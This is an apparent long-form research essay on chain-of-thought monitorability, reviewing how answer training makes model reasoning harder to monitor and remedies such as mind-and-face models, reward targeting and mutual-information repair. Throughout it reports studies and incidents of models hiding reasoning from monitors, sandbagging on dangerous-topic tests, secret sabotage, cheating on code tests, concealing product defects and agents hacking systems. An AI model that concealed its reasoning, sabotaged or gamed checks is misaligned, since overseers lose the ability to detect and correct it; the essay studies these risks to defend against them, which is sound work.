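The central premise comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI wrote that for a release on this scale, the "main lever" for avoiding harm is the model's own alignment (roughly, whether it tries to do the right thing by human standards), and that "there is no substitute for this". OpenAI uses monitoring to learn how its models misbehave and as a further layer of protection. It had measured a substantial fall in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning, but released the model because in its tests Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect safety and security restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists both the better alignment and the lower monitorability. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, likewise wrote that models may be getting safer while getting harder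 to monitor.

A developer might accept less informative reasoning if more answer training prevents enough misbehaviour to make up for it. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 100 of every million tasks and a monitor catches 90% of these cases, so that 10 get through. More answer training halves the bad cases to 50, but the reasoning becomes less informative and the monitor now catches only 80%, so 10 still get through. If the monitor still caught 85%, fewer would get through and the public would be better off.

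An agent can do damage even when a monitor catches it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own training and testing. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. An agent can do a lot in that time. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Training that prevents a harmful act avoids the delay and some of the investigation.

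Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine needs a safe and accurate reply. Even if a monitor blocks a bad reply, the user still lacks a good one. If a developer trained answers less in order to protect the reasoning, users would get worse answers now, in exchange for a better chance of detecting some other misbehaviour later. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and also applied its alignment training at more stages of reinforcement learning. It improved the reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and trained models to be more honest about their actions and limitations.

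OpenAI's Pachocki gives monitoring more weight than the system card does. Three days after the card appeared, he wrote that the ability to check alignment techniques is "arguably even more important" than the techniques themselves. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will extend its training to new situations, so developers have to check how it behaves. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

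The arithmetic above assumes that the developer knows how often the model misbehaves, and developers partly rely on the reasoning to find out. To check whether Astra had behaved better in a simulation only because it recognised a test, OpenAI excluded the tasks in which the reasoning of Astra or the comparison model mentioned being tested. The improvement remained, but this check would miss a model that recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, objects that OpenAI bases key evidence of Astra's alignment on reasoning that it also describes as less informative. His objection has more force for anything that depends on why the model acted than for behaviour that developers can see directly, such as deleting files without permission.

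### The argument from necessity

The loss is easier to accept if spillover mainly removes text that a monitor doesn't need. One reason to think it does is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. On those tasks, training on answers can remove comments and asides, but it can't remove the steps the model needs without making it fail.

The update formula supports this. Suppose the model in the worked example needs the candid steps to solve the task and earns nothing for an unsolved task. The success rate of bland reasoning then falls from 90% to zero, while candid reasoning stays at 50%. The gradient becomes 0.2 × 0.8 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.08, so training makes candid reasoning more common. If the penalty outweighed the reward for solving the task, the model would do better to stop attempting it, which is what the developer wants when the task is a form of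 cheating.

The best-known evidence comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers included Rohin Shah, who had criticised the first spillover experiments. One experiment tested whether models could hide that they were reasoning about a particular topic. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work as showing that monitors did perfectly or almost perfectly when the task required written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues argued that earlier failures of monitoring had all occurred on tasks the model could do without written reasoning, where the text could be a justification for an answer the model had already worked out internally.

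That result came from 2025 models, but a later test on Astra supports the same conclusion. OpenAI gave the model a software task and a secret second task, to solve a maths problem and hide the numerical answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it could not solve them without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions caught it every time. Mowshowitz points out that maths is unusually hard to do in one's head and that the monitor was already looking for a secret maths problem. The test is therefore good evidence that Astra cannot easily disguise long calculations, but weaker evidence that it could not hide plans a monitor isn't looking for.

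The models in the 2025 spillover experiments also mostly left out optional steps, but in the hint and terminal experiments the monitor needed those steps.

### What rewards for correct answers do

The evidence, including OpenAI's finding on its 2025 models, suggests that reinforcement learning on answers does not always damage readable reasoning, at least when the reward is for getting the answer right. If it always did, even necessary reasoning would offer limited comfort. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, by Zidi Xiong, Shan Chen and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University, tracked monitorability through the training of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and another with 1.5 billion parameters.

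They trained copies of each model on mathematics, code, science or instruction following, and on mixtures of these. The instruction-following tasks required answers to satisfy explicit constraints. Rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. They then tested the models, mostly with questions that contained a hint. Another model judged from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. The table shows changes in g-mean², averaged over both models and several kinds of test.

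| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, though the first column slightly overstates the early gain because it uses the best point in the first 300 steps. The averages also leave out some losses. Training Qwen3-4B only on science made it much less monitorable on code and on tests for deliberate underperformance. Better task performance did not reliably come with more monitorable reasoning.

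Training conditions also mattered. When the researchers trained the smaller model on easy mathematics problems, its average score ended at 0.39. When they trained it on hard ones, the score ended at 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from a coin toss. They suspect that the model solved the hard problems too rarely to learn from them. Raising its response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29. Frontier developers train on long responses and difficult problems, although problems that are too hard for a small model may be easy for theirs.

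The researchers also looked for the cause of the gains. More monitorable versions of the models tended to give less varied responses and attend more to the prompt. They did not attend more to the reasoning when writing the answer, and often attended less. Since the hint was in the prompt, a model that kept referring back to the prompt could score well. The researchers therefore warn of a "false sense of monitorability". As a check, they changed the conclusion of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed with it. This measure mostly rose and fell with g-mean² in Qwen3-4B, but did so less consistently in the smaller model.

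*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also found that rewarding results alone did not ensure that the reasoning contributed to the answer, or that its steps were explicit enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. Adding rewards for these two properties improved both and preserved accuracy, but a developer who did this would be grading the reasoning.

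The concealment in the spillover experiments came from penalising answers for unwelcome content, and none of this training did that. The Harvard study therefore shows that optimising answers is not harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that safety training is harmless. The gains from instruction following suggest a way to reduce the harm. Those tasks reward the form of the answer, as style training does, but they state the rule in the prompt. If Yan and Hewitt are right that models reason mainly about what is in the prompt, developers might reduce the loss of readable reasoning by telling the model what they are grading, though nobody appears to have tested this for safety training.

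### Innocent working and missing motives

The argument from necessity has a gap, because a model that must write something may not have to write what the monitor needs. Mowshowitz compares the model to someone plotting a revolution who knows that the secret police will read his notebook. He can still use it to record train times and the price of eggs, provided that he never writes down what they are for. A model might likewise need written reasoning to carry out a plan but not to remember the plan's purpose. In that case, a penalty on answers can remove the purpose from the reasoning without hurting task performance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes the general point that training on a task preserves what the task needs but "need not preserve distinctions that matter only to a monitor".

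Bürger and colleagues tested this directly. They gave open models, chiefly Qwen3-8B, problems with many possible answers, such as choosing among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's records. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. Then they deleted one fact from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and compared the results over at least a thousand responses.

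Suppose the model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when the prompt gives the patient's sex and 40% when it does not. Then at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20% of the right diagnoses depended on this fact, so monitorable reasoning should describe its influence at least 20% of the time. On the thyroid cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never described either influence. Earlier training might have taught the model to avoid remarks about a patient's sex, but that would hardly explain why the reasoning also left out the influence of the thyroxine entry.

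Sex and the thyroxine entry influenced the model's answers mostly by shaping its written reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention them. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had instead done the hard part in writing and added the influence at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without the relevant fact, up to the point where it had settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the prompt, held the reasoning fixed and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

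Bürger and colleagues propose to replace the simple division into necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels:

- **Level 0:** the model may be able to reach the answer without written reasoning.
- **Level 1:** it needs the reasoning to reach the answer, but perhaps not to deal with the property that the monitor is looking for.
- **Level 2:** it needs the reasoning to deal with that property too, though the property may only tilt the argument slightly at many points.
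- **Level 3:** it has to spend a long unbroken stretch of processing mainly on that property.

The researchers found failures at the first three levels and expect monitoring to become reliable only at the last level, if the stretch is long enough. They think Emmons and colleagues' tasks very likely belonged at that level, which would reconcile the two sets of results. The researchers tested only harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion parameters, and they did not train any model to hide anything.

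The argument from necessity therefore applies to fewer cases than it first seemed to. A scheme that requires a long calculation about how to avoid detection may well remain visible in the reasoning, but a bias or a decision to do badly on a test may not. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to hide this, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

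Even this narrower protection shrinks as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the difficulty, measured in working time, of competition mathematics problems that models can solve half the time without written reasoning. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate its figure. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining and some architecture changes increase what models can do without written reasoning. They expect monitoring through the reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

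This also makes spillover more harmful. When a model no longer needs to write out the steps of a task, a penalty on answers can remove those steps without reducing the reward for the task. A developer who uses the same safety training on each new model could therefore lose more of the reasoning each time.

### Measuring at each release

Those who would accept some loss can answer that developers don't need to know its size in advance, because they can measure each new model's monitorability and change course if the loss becomes too large. This fits the general approach in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* of taking incremental steps and continuing to test, because theory alone cannot predict every problem.

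The Astra release shows how such measurement can be useful. OpenAI found that much of the decline came from shorter reasoning. In several tests, the gap to GPT-5.6 Sol largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long. Monitors were also much better at detecting sabotage when they could see actions. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage the company's software, and a sensitive monitor with access to everything the model wrote and did missed almost none of the sabotage. OpenAI extended its monitoring of reasoning and actions to all external use of Astra with tools. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes combining such monitoring with alignment, isolated test environments and safeguards that block actions outright.

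OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes delay its own work when it measures a danger. In August 2026, it said that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run because of the Hugging Face incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability. But when it measured a substantial loss of monitorability a few weeks later, it released the model and promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit it had yet to specify.

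The measurements may also become less reliable. In a coding test, the monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI told the model to be less monitorable than when it told the model to be more monitorable. Astra did not seem able to become more open than usual on request, which makes it harder for the model to fake openness during a test, but it could still write less outside the test. OpenAI concludes that a misaligned model might be able to mislead its developers about how well they can monitor it.

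Acting on a bad result is difficult too. When Astra came out, OpenAI was still investigating why the model had become much better at controlling its reasoning, and whether future training runs could reverse this. A developer who discovers the loss only after training can add other safeguards or delay the release, but has to train again to recover what the reasoning used to reveal. If answer training is part of the cause, it may be easier to change how that training affects the reasoning from the start.

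## The case for separating answer training from the reasoning

Spillover has two identifiable sources. The update contains a term that multiplies the output penalty by the reasoning gradient, and the same weights generate both the reasoning and the answer. Some researchers therefore treat the conflict between safe answers and readable reasoning as partly an engineering problem. If developers could apply the training pressure to the answer alone, they would have less need to choose between the two. They might do this by using two models, changing the update or changing the order of training. They could also train answers as usual and repair the reasoning afterwards.

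### Using two models

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed having one model write the reasoning and another write the answer. The design was first known as "shoggoth and face", after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, but researchers now call it "mind and face".

A commenter on the July 2025 spillover experiments sketched how a company might split the work between a "mind" and a "face". The mind, the company's flagship model, would reason at length and reach a conclusion. The face would read the reasoning and conclusion and write the reply, and only the face would have to satisfy whoever grades the replies. A third model could summarise the reasoning for users, leaving out dangerous details and personal information. Companies that hide the raw reasoning already have a model summarise it, so part of this setup already exists.

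The July experiments tested a simpler version, in which the researchers trained both models together on the same reward:

update to the mind = (task reward + output penalty) × reasoning gradient

update to the face = (task reward + output penalty) × answer gradient

This separation blocks the parametric route, because changing the face's weights to keep a topic out of its answers does not change the mind's weights. The conditional route stays open, because the penalty is still used to update the mind. If candid reasoning makes the face more likely to write something the grader penalises, the mind learns to reason less candidly, even though it never writes an answer. When the researchers penalised the word "detector", using two models sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs.

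The face is also a capable language model, and the mind's reasoning shows a monitor only what the mind planned. Yan and Hewitt's models learned to write overlong answers after reasoning about how to keep them short. A face could learn to do the same even if the mind's reasoning stayed candid. A smaller, weaker face would limit this risk and be cheaper to run.

### Changing the update

Reward targeting keeps one model and deletes the product of the output penalty and the reasoning gradient:

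update = task reward × reasoning gradient + (task reward + output penalty) × answer gradient

The reasoning is now trained only on whether the model completed the task, while the answer is still trained on both rewards. The training program identifies which tokens belong to the reasoning, so it can apply a different reward to each part.

In the earlier worked example, grading answers raised the share of bland reasoning from its initial 20%. Suppose the developer treats that grade as an output penalty and adds a separate reward for solving the task. If candid and bland reasoning solve the task equally often, the task reward's effects cancel out on average and the share of bland reasoning stays at 20%. If candid reasoning solves the task 70% of the time and bland reasoning 50%, the gradient on bland reasoning is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.032, so candid reasoning becomes more common.

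Under ordinary training, the model improves its answers partly by switching to reasoning that makes an acceptable answer easy to write. With reward targeting, it has to learn to write acceptable answers after the candid reasoning it already produces, which is harder.

This method blocks the conditional route but not the parametric one, since the same weights still produce both the reasoning and the answer. Another commenter suggested giving the model separate vocabularies for reasoning and answers. That would prevent the simplest kind of parametric spillover, in which the last layer makes a word less likely everywhere, but the rest of the network would still be shared. Reward targeting also doesn't help when the task reward is faulty, because that reward still trains the reasoning.

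### How well the remedies worked

In a November 2025 paper, Drori and colleagues tested mind and face, reward targeting, and both together in the terminal, polynomial and hint settings. The table gives approximate averages for the combination and for ordinary training under the penalty. The detection rate is how often the test used for the penalty found the penalised content in the reasoning.

| Setting | Detection rate, penalty only | Detection rate, both remedies | Training reward, penalty only | Training reward, both remedies |
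|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, forbidden word | 0 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal, model as judge | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Polynomials | Near 0 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hints | Low | Similar to training without a penalty | High | Near 0 |

The terminal results are the most encouraging. Combining the two remedies removed all the measured spillover without lowering the training reward. Each remedy helped less on its own, which fits the idea that both routes contribute to spillover. On the polynomials, the combination restored most of the expanded derivatives that the penalty had removed from the reasoning.

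But separation can only protect candid reasoning that the model would otherwise write, so the restored reasoning may still be uninformative. With the model as judge, the detection rate in the terminal task was only about 0.17 when the researchers trained without any penalty. The two remedies brought it back to roughly that level, so the reasoning still often failed to mention that the model had read the checking program.

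In the hint setting, either remedy alone preserved some of the model's mentions of the hint but lowered the training reward. With both, the model mentioned the hint about as often as it did without a penalty, but its training reward fell almost to zero. This reward was the sum of the task reward and the penalty, so a low total could mean that the model answered wrongly or that it answered correctly and lost the credit by mentioning the hint. Either way, training failed to produce a model that reasoned openly and still earned a high reward. The hint setting had also produced some of the clearest concealment, so the remedies lowered the reward most in the setting where a developer would have most wanted to use them.

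Drori and colleagues recommend testing the remedies on frontier models and looking for versions that use little extra computing power and barely reduce performance, rather than presenting them as ready to use. They also want developers to train frontier models in environments built to produce spillover, and to check whether their existing safety training already causes it. They ask any developer that cites readable reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, to explain what it did about spillover. Developers could do this now because it requires no new method.

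### Teaching safety at a different stage

Developers can also change when safety training happens. If they use supervised examples to train a model to behave safely before reinforcement learning begins, graders will find less to penalise later. Another option is to limit the grading of harmlessness and style to a short final stage, much as DeepSeek did with R1.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training of the company's o-series models, a prominent early example of the supervised approach. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave a model safety-related requests and the relevant written safety rules, and recorded how the model reasoned about the rules and answered. Another model with access to the rules filtered the responses. OpenAI removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the remaining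 reasoning and answers, so it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. OpenAI then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that also had access to the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace for a pornographic website, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its reasoning, notices that the user is trying to trick it, works through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A monitor reading this reasoning would learn a lot about why the model refused.

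The training examples in this supervised stage include the reasoning, so the stage does not separate safety training from it. OpenAI describes the whole method as a mix of process-based and outcome-based supervision. The examples teach the model how to think about a dangerous request, whereas a penalty only makes some of its existing thoughts less common. Learning from examples may reduce the pressure from later grading, but it also teaches the model what safe reasoning is supposed to look like. A monitor may then find the rules recited in the reasoning whether or not they determined the answer.

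*SAVeR²* (2026) goes further in this direction by training a model, before reinforcement learning, on reasoning that follows a fixed pattern: assess the request, identify the danger, justify the decision, then refuse and redirect the user. This is meant to make the model safer and the later training more stable. A standard form should be easy for a monitor to read, but as the traces become more alike, they are likely to reveal less about how the model handled any particular request.

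The review of open models raises the question of whether heavy supervised training on reasoning leads to obfuscation, as reinforcement learning can. A commenter on the July experiments suggested training a model on examples that never mention the detector, then applying ordinary reinforcement learning to see whether the word "detector" stays rare in the reasoning. If it did, that would show that a model can learn to leave things out from examples alone.

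OpenAI kept the supervised stage when it changed its safety training for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the examples taught the model to choose between answering fully, giving only general information, and refusing while suggesting alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two reward models read the prompt and the final response. One scored helpfulness, *h*, and the other scored safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward was their product:

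reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose a user asks for instructions for a weapon. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A refusal with useful alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. In a controlled comparison with training that taught the model either to comply or to refuse, the new method made answers safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes. It also raised the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale. However, the reinforcement learning graded only outputs, so spillover could still occur by both routes after the supervised stage.

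Reward targeting is also awkward when the reward is a product. A developer can rewrite *h* × *s* as *h* − *h* × (1 − *s*) and treat the second part as the output penalty. Removing that part from the reasoning's update leaves only *h*. In the weapon example, reasoning that leads to the complete answer would then earn 1, while reasoning that leads to the refusal would earn only 0.6. Training would encourage the model to reason towards the dangerous answer while teaching it not to give that answer. A developer could avoid this by not updating the reasoning on dangerous requests. But the two approaches still conflict, because deliberative alignment relies on reasoning to make answers safe and reward targeting keeps the safety grade out of the reasoning's update.

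Later training can also weaken the effects of early safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training in reasoning can make a model less safe, and that restoring the safety can reduce its reasoning ability, a loss some researchers call a safety tax. It proposes training the model on safety reasoning that the model generates itself. According to a summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, deliberative alignment greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, lying, falsified work and hidden rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and later training for capability eroded the benefit. Jia and colleagues found that even without a later stage, supervised safety training produced unstable gains that carried over poorly between models, and that it made the models worse at reasoning. A developer who relies on early examples may therefore still need to grade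 answers near the end of training.

A short final stage limits both how far the reasoning can drift and how much the answers can improve. If the developer in the worked example stopped after five updates, bland reasoning would rise only from 20% to 26%, but acceptable answers would rise only from 58% to 60%, compared with 86% after about 50 updates. The example exaggerates the conflict because it lets the answers improve only through a change in the reasoning. A real model can also learn to write better answers directly, and a short stage works well if the model learns this quickly.

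*Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes two less common arrangements. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour before its reasoning training, then used reinforcement learning on preferences afterwards. For GLM-4.5, Zhipu AI trained separate expert models for reasoning, general chat and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate all three. Separate experts prevent the chat grades from affecting the reasoning expert's weights, much as mind and face does, but the final model has a single set of weights. The reviewers warn that its reasoning on agent tasks, which matters more for monitoring, might differ from its reasoning about mathematics.

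The same review lists as an open question whether harmful reasoning would be less obfuscated if preference training came before reasoning training instead of after it. No published experiment appears to have compared the two orders for their effect on monitorability. A developer could run the comparison by swapping the stages while keeping each stage's data and length the same.

### Repairing the reasoning afterwards

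A developer could instead accept that training will make the reasoning less informative and add a later stage to reverse this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker, Christos Louizos and David Krueger propose a stage that increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. That is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who has already seen the prompt.

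To estimate it, the model writes *n* responses to a prompt *x*, each with reasoning *z* and output *y*. The reward for response *i* is:

reward = (1 ÷ length of *yᵢ*) × [log p(*yᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log(average over *k* of p(*yᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*))]

The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning, and the second measures its average probability after the reasoning from all *n* responses, including its own. Suppose there are four responses and the output is a single token. If its probability is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because the output is equally likely whichever reasoning comes before it.

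The objective therefore provides little training signal when a model always behaves the same way. If the model cheated with exactly the same code in every response, the reward would be zero no matter how openly it wrote about cheating.

Mutual information also does not guarantee that a person can understand the reasoning. A model could begin its reasoning with "Okay" whenever it was going to cheat and with "Right" whenever it was not. The first word would then predict the behaviour perfectly, but only someone who knew the code could use it to detect cheating. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper that introduced the objective, showed that monitoring requires some mutual information between reasoning and output, but that this is not enough.

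To discourage private codes, the repair method limits how far training can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning. If "Okay" did not lead to cheating before, the limit penalizes giving it that meaning. The method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the responses, so that training concentrates on the rest. Like reward targeting, it sends different signals to the two parts of a response, applying the mutual-information gradient only to the reasoning tokens and the gradient from the limit only to the output tokens.

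The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. They trained the first, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly about difficult science questions. A judge scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it was understandable and contained the steps needed for the answer. The average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair stage then recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* claims in its abstract that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability, which overstates these results.

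The other two models misbehaved. One was a small Qwen model that the researchers had trained to pass the visible tests on programming problems while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The other was a copy of GPT-OSS-120B working in simulated customer support. Its training documents taught it to conceal product defects, then stated that a monitor was reading its reasoning and that signs of concealment could lead to its shutdown. The documents contained no examples of obfuscated reasoning, but the model's reasoning still became less open.

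| Model | Misbehaviour before repair | Misbehaviour after repair | Share caught before | Share caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer support | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

For the programming model, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, and genuine solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Uncaught cheating fell from about 851 cases per 1,000 attempts to 167. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less, since the number would still have fallen to about 262 if the monitor had stayed as weak as before.

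The researchers call this replacement, meaning that the model moves towards other reasoning it could already produce, which leads to a different output. In revelation, by contrast, the model behaves as before but writes more openly about it. The researchers combined reasoning from one version of the programming model with code from the other and found that replacement explained most of the rise in genuine solutions. The monitor also caught a higher share of the cheating, which suggests some revelation too. Replacement is welcome, but a developer who wants an accurate view of a model's bad habits might prefer to see them before the repair removes some of them.

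Without the limit on changing outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the programming model's cheating, but false alarms rose to 20.1% and only 20.7% of the attempts were genuine solutions. The customer-support model did better without the limit and stopped denying defects altogether, so the best setting depends on the task. Longer reasoning explained little of the gain in programming. When the researchers rewarded length until the reasoning was about as long, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

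The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately degraded. The researchers took a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and had monitors read part of its reasoning about harmful requests, then predict whether the final response would be safe. After training, one monitor's accuracy, averaged over the safe and unsafe cases, rose from 64% to 75% on one set of requests and by about five percentage points on two others. The reasoning also less often contained plans to comply that the model did not carry out, which had misled the monitor into expecting harm.

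None of the three degraded models lost its readable reasoning because its answers were graded. The customer-support model comes closest, since nobody graded its reasoning, but it learned from documents about monitoring, not from penalties on its replies. It is therefore still unknown whether the repair would reverse ordinary spillover. The hint experiment would be a good test, because the researchers know that the model must have used the hint.

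### Is rewarding informative reasoning a form of pressure?

The repair stage puts pressure on the reasoning because it changes how likely the reasoning tokens are, so using it would break a strict rule against training the chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* argues that the kind of pressure matters. The reward uses neither a monitor's verdicts nor labels for good or bad behaviour, so it does not give the model a particular monitor to evade. In the OpenAI experiment that penalised bad thoughts, the agent received more reward when the monitor flagged nothing, whereas in the repair stage the model receives more reward when its reasoning helps predict its output, even if it cheats in that output.

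This is a good reason to expect less concealment, though the researchers acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee it. They also tested whether the repair made GPT-OSS-120B better at following instructions about the form of its reasoning, which might help a model evade monitors, and found no meaningful improvement after adjusting for length. When they removed copies of the final answer from the reasoning, most of the gain in monitorability remained, so the models had not simply learned to state their answers early.

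The reward can still favour the wrong information. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Be Monitored* that text can predict an output without describing the property that a monitor cares about. For example, a trace might reveal which programming functions a model will use, but not that it chose them to fool the tests. Developers could also become too confident in reasoning that does well on a benchmark but fails under another monitor. The researchers behind the repair method warn about this, and have not yet established whether the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

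Fu and colleagues at Yale trained models more directly to describe what influenced them. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as an extra medical finding, a suggested answer or an incentive to lie. In one method, they instructed a copy of the model to explain how it had used or rejected the extra material. Another model screened the responses, and the original model then learned to produce them without the instructions. A related method gave the model feedback on its own responses. A third made a judge's assessment of the reasoning part of the reward, which is much closer to the grading that OpenAI warned against.

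All three methods generally improved monitorability, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because a model might have given the suggested answer without the hint. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. The hint then caused at least 60% of the suggested answers given with it. If a monitor detects the hint's influence in 48% of the suggested answers given with the hint, it may be catching anywhere from 13% to 80% of those the hint caused. Guan and colleagues' original score uses the higher figure. After one method, a small Qwen model's monitorability on logic problems rose 12 points when scored by the upper bound but fell 6 points when scored by the lower. The monitor might have become better at finding the hint's influence, or just more likely to report it where the answer would have been the same without the hint.

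*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that earlier attempts to reward models directly for a monitor's accuracy brought limited and inconsistent gains. A yes-or-no verdict gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning. Detailed examples and the mutual-information reward provide more guidance.

*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes a different fix, which is to train a model to stop its internal processing early when the next token is easy to predict. The model would then have less hidden computation available and might put more of its thinking into words. This addresses a growing weakness of monitoring, since neither mind and face nor reward targeting can expose a step that the model didn't need to write down. But the proposal is a research plan, and its supporters still have to show that it improves monitoring.

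### What separation costs

A company that uses mind and face has to keep two sets of weights in memory. The face also has to process all the text the mind has read and written before it can begin its answer. The design needs at most about twice the computation, because the company could run both models for every token and use the output of whichever one's turn it was to write. The July researchers didn't try to make the design efficient, and found that training in the terminal task with the judge took 30% longer for the same number of episodes. A smaller face could reduce the extra time. A company that already runs a separate summariser may find the added memory and computation acceptable.

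The loss of performance is harder to judge. The remedies caused no measurable loss in the terminal and polynomial tasks, but they eliminated nearly all of the training reward in the hint task. Nobody knows which of these results a frontier model would resemble, and a company is unlikely to adopt a method that could ruin part of an expensive training run. It could first test the remedies on a smaller model from the same family, with the safety rewards it already uses.

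Agents pose a more basic problem. The training program can easily tell reasoning from output in a conversation with one question and one answer, but an agent takes many turns and reads its earlier outputs on later ones. If the face has learned not to mention that it opened a forbidden file, the mind reads a record without that admission on the next turn, and its own reasoning may not mention the file either. Neither using two models nor changing the update removes this influence.

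The mutual-information method also takes a lot of compute on long tasks, because developers would have to sample and score many possible continuations. When an agent works out a plan in a message to another agent, the message is both reasoning and output, so a developer who grades it for safety or honesty is grading the plan directly.

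## The case for making readable reasoning a limit on training

Neither using two models nor changing the update can fully protect the reasoning of an agent that plans in its messages to others. A third view is that developers should decide in advance how much monitorability they are prepared to lose. If a model lost more than that, its developer would stop the training, return to an earlier version or change the method, even if the training was making the answers safer.

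People who would accept some loss of monitorability also want to measure it, but they would weigh it against other things. Let *A* be the share of acceptable answers and *M* the monitorability score, g-mean². A developer who weighs the two picks the version of the model with the highest *A* + *wM*, where *w* is the weight given to monitorability. A developer who sets a limit *L* picks the version with the highest *A* among those with *M* ≥ *L*. Suppose an early version has *A* = 0.86 and *M* = 0.70, and a later one has *A* = 0.92 and *M* = 0.50. With *w* = 0.2, the early version scores 1.00 and the later one 1.02, so the first developer ships the later one. With *L* = 0.65, the second developer ships the early one, and would do so even if all of the later version's answers were acceptable.

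### Why the two losses are unequal

The argument for a limit is that bad answers and uninformative reasoning do different kinds of damage. A user or grader can often see that an answer is bad, and the developer can then correct the model. When the reasoning becomes less informative, the developer loses a way to find the remaining faults, including those that safety training failed to remove.

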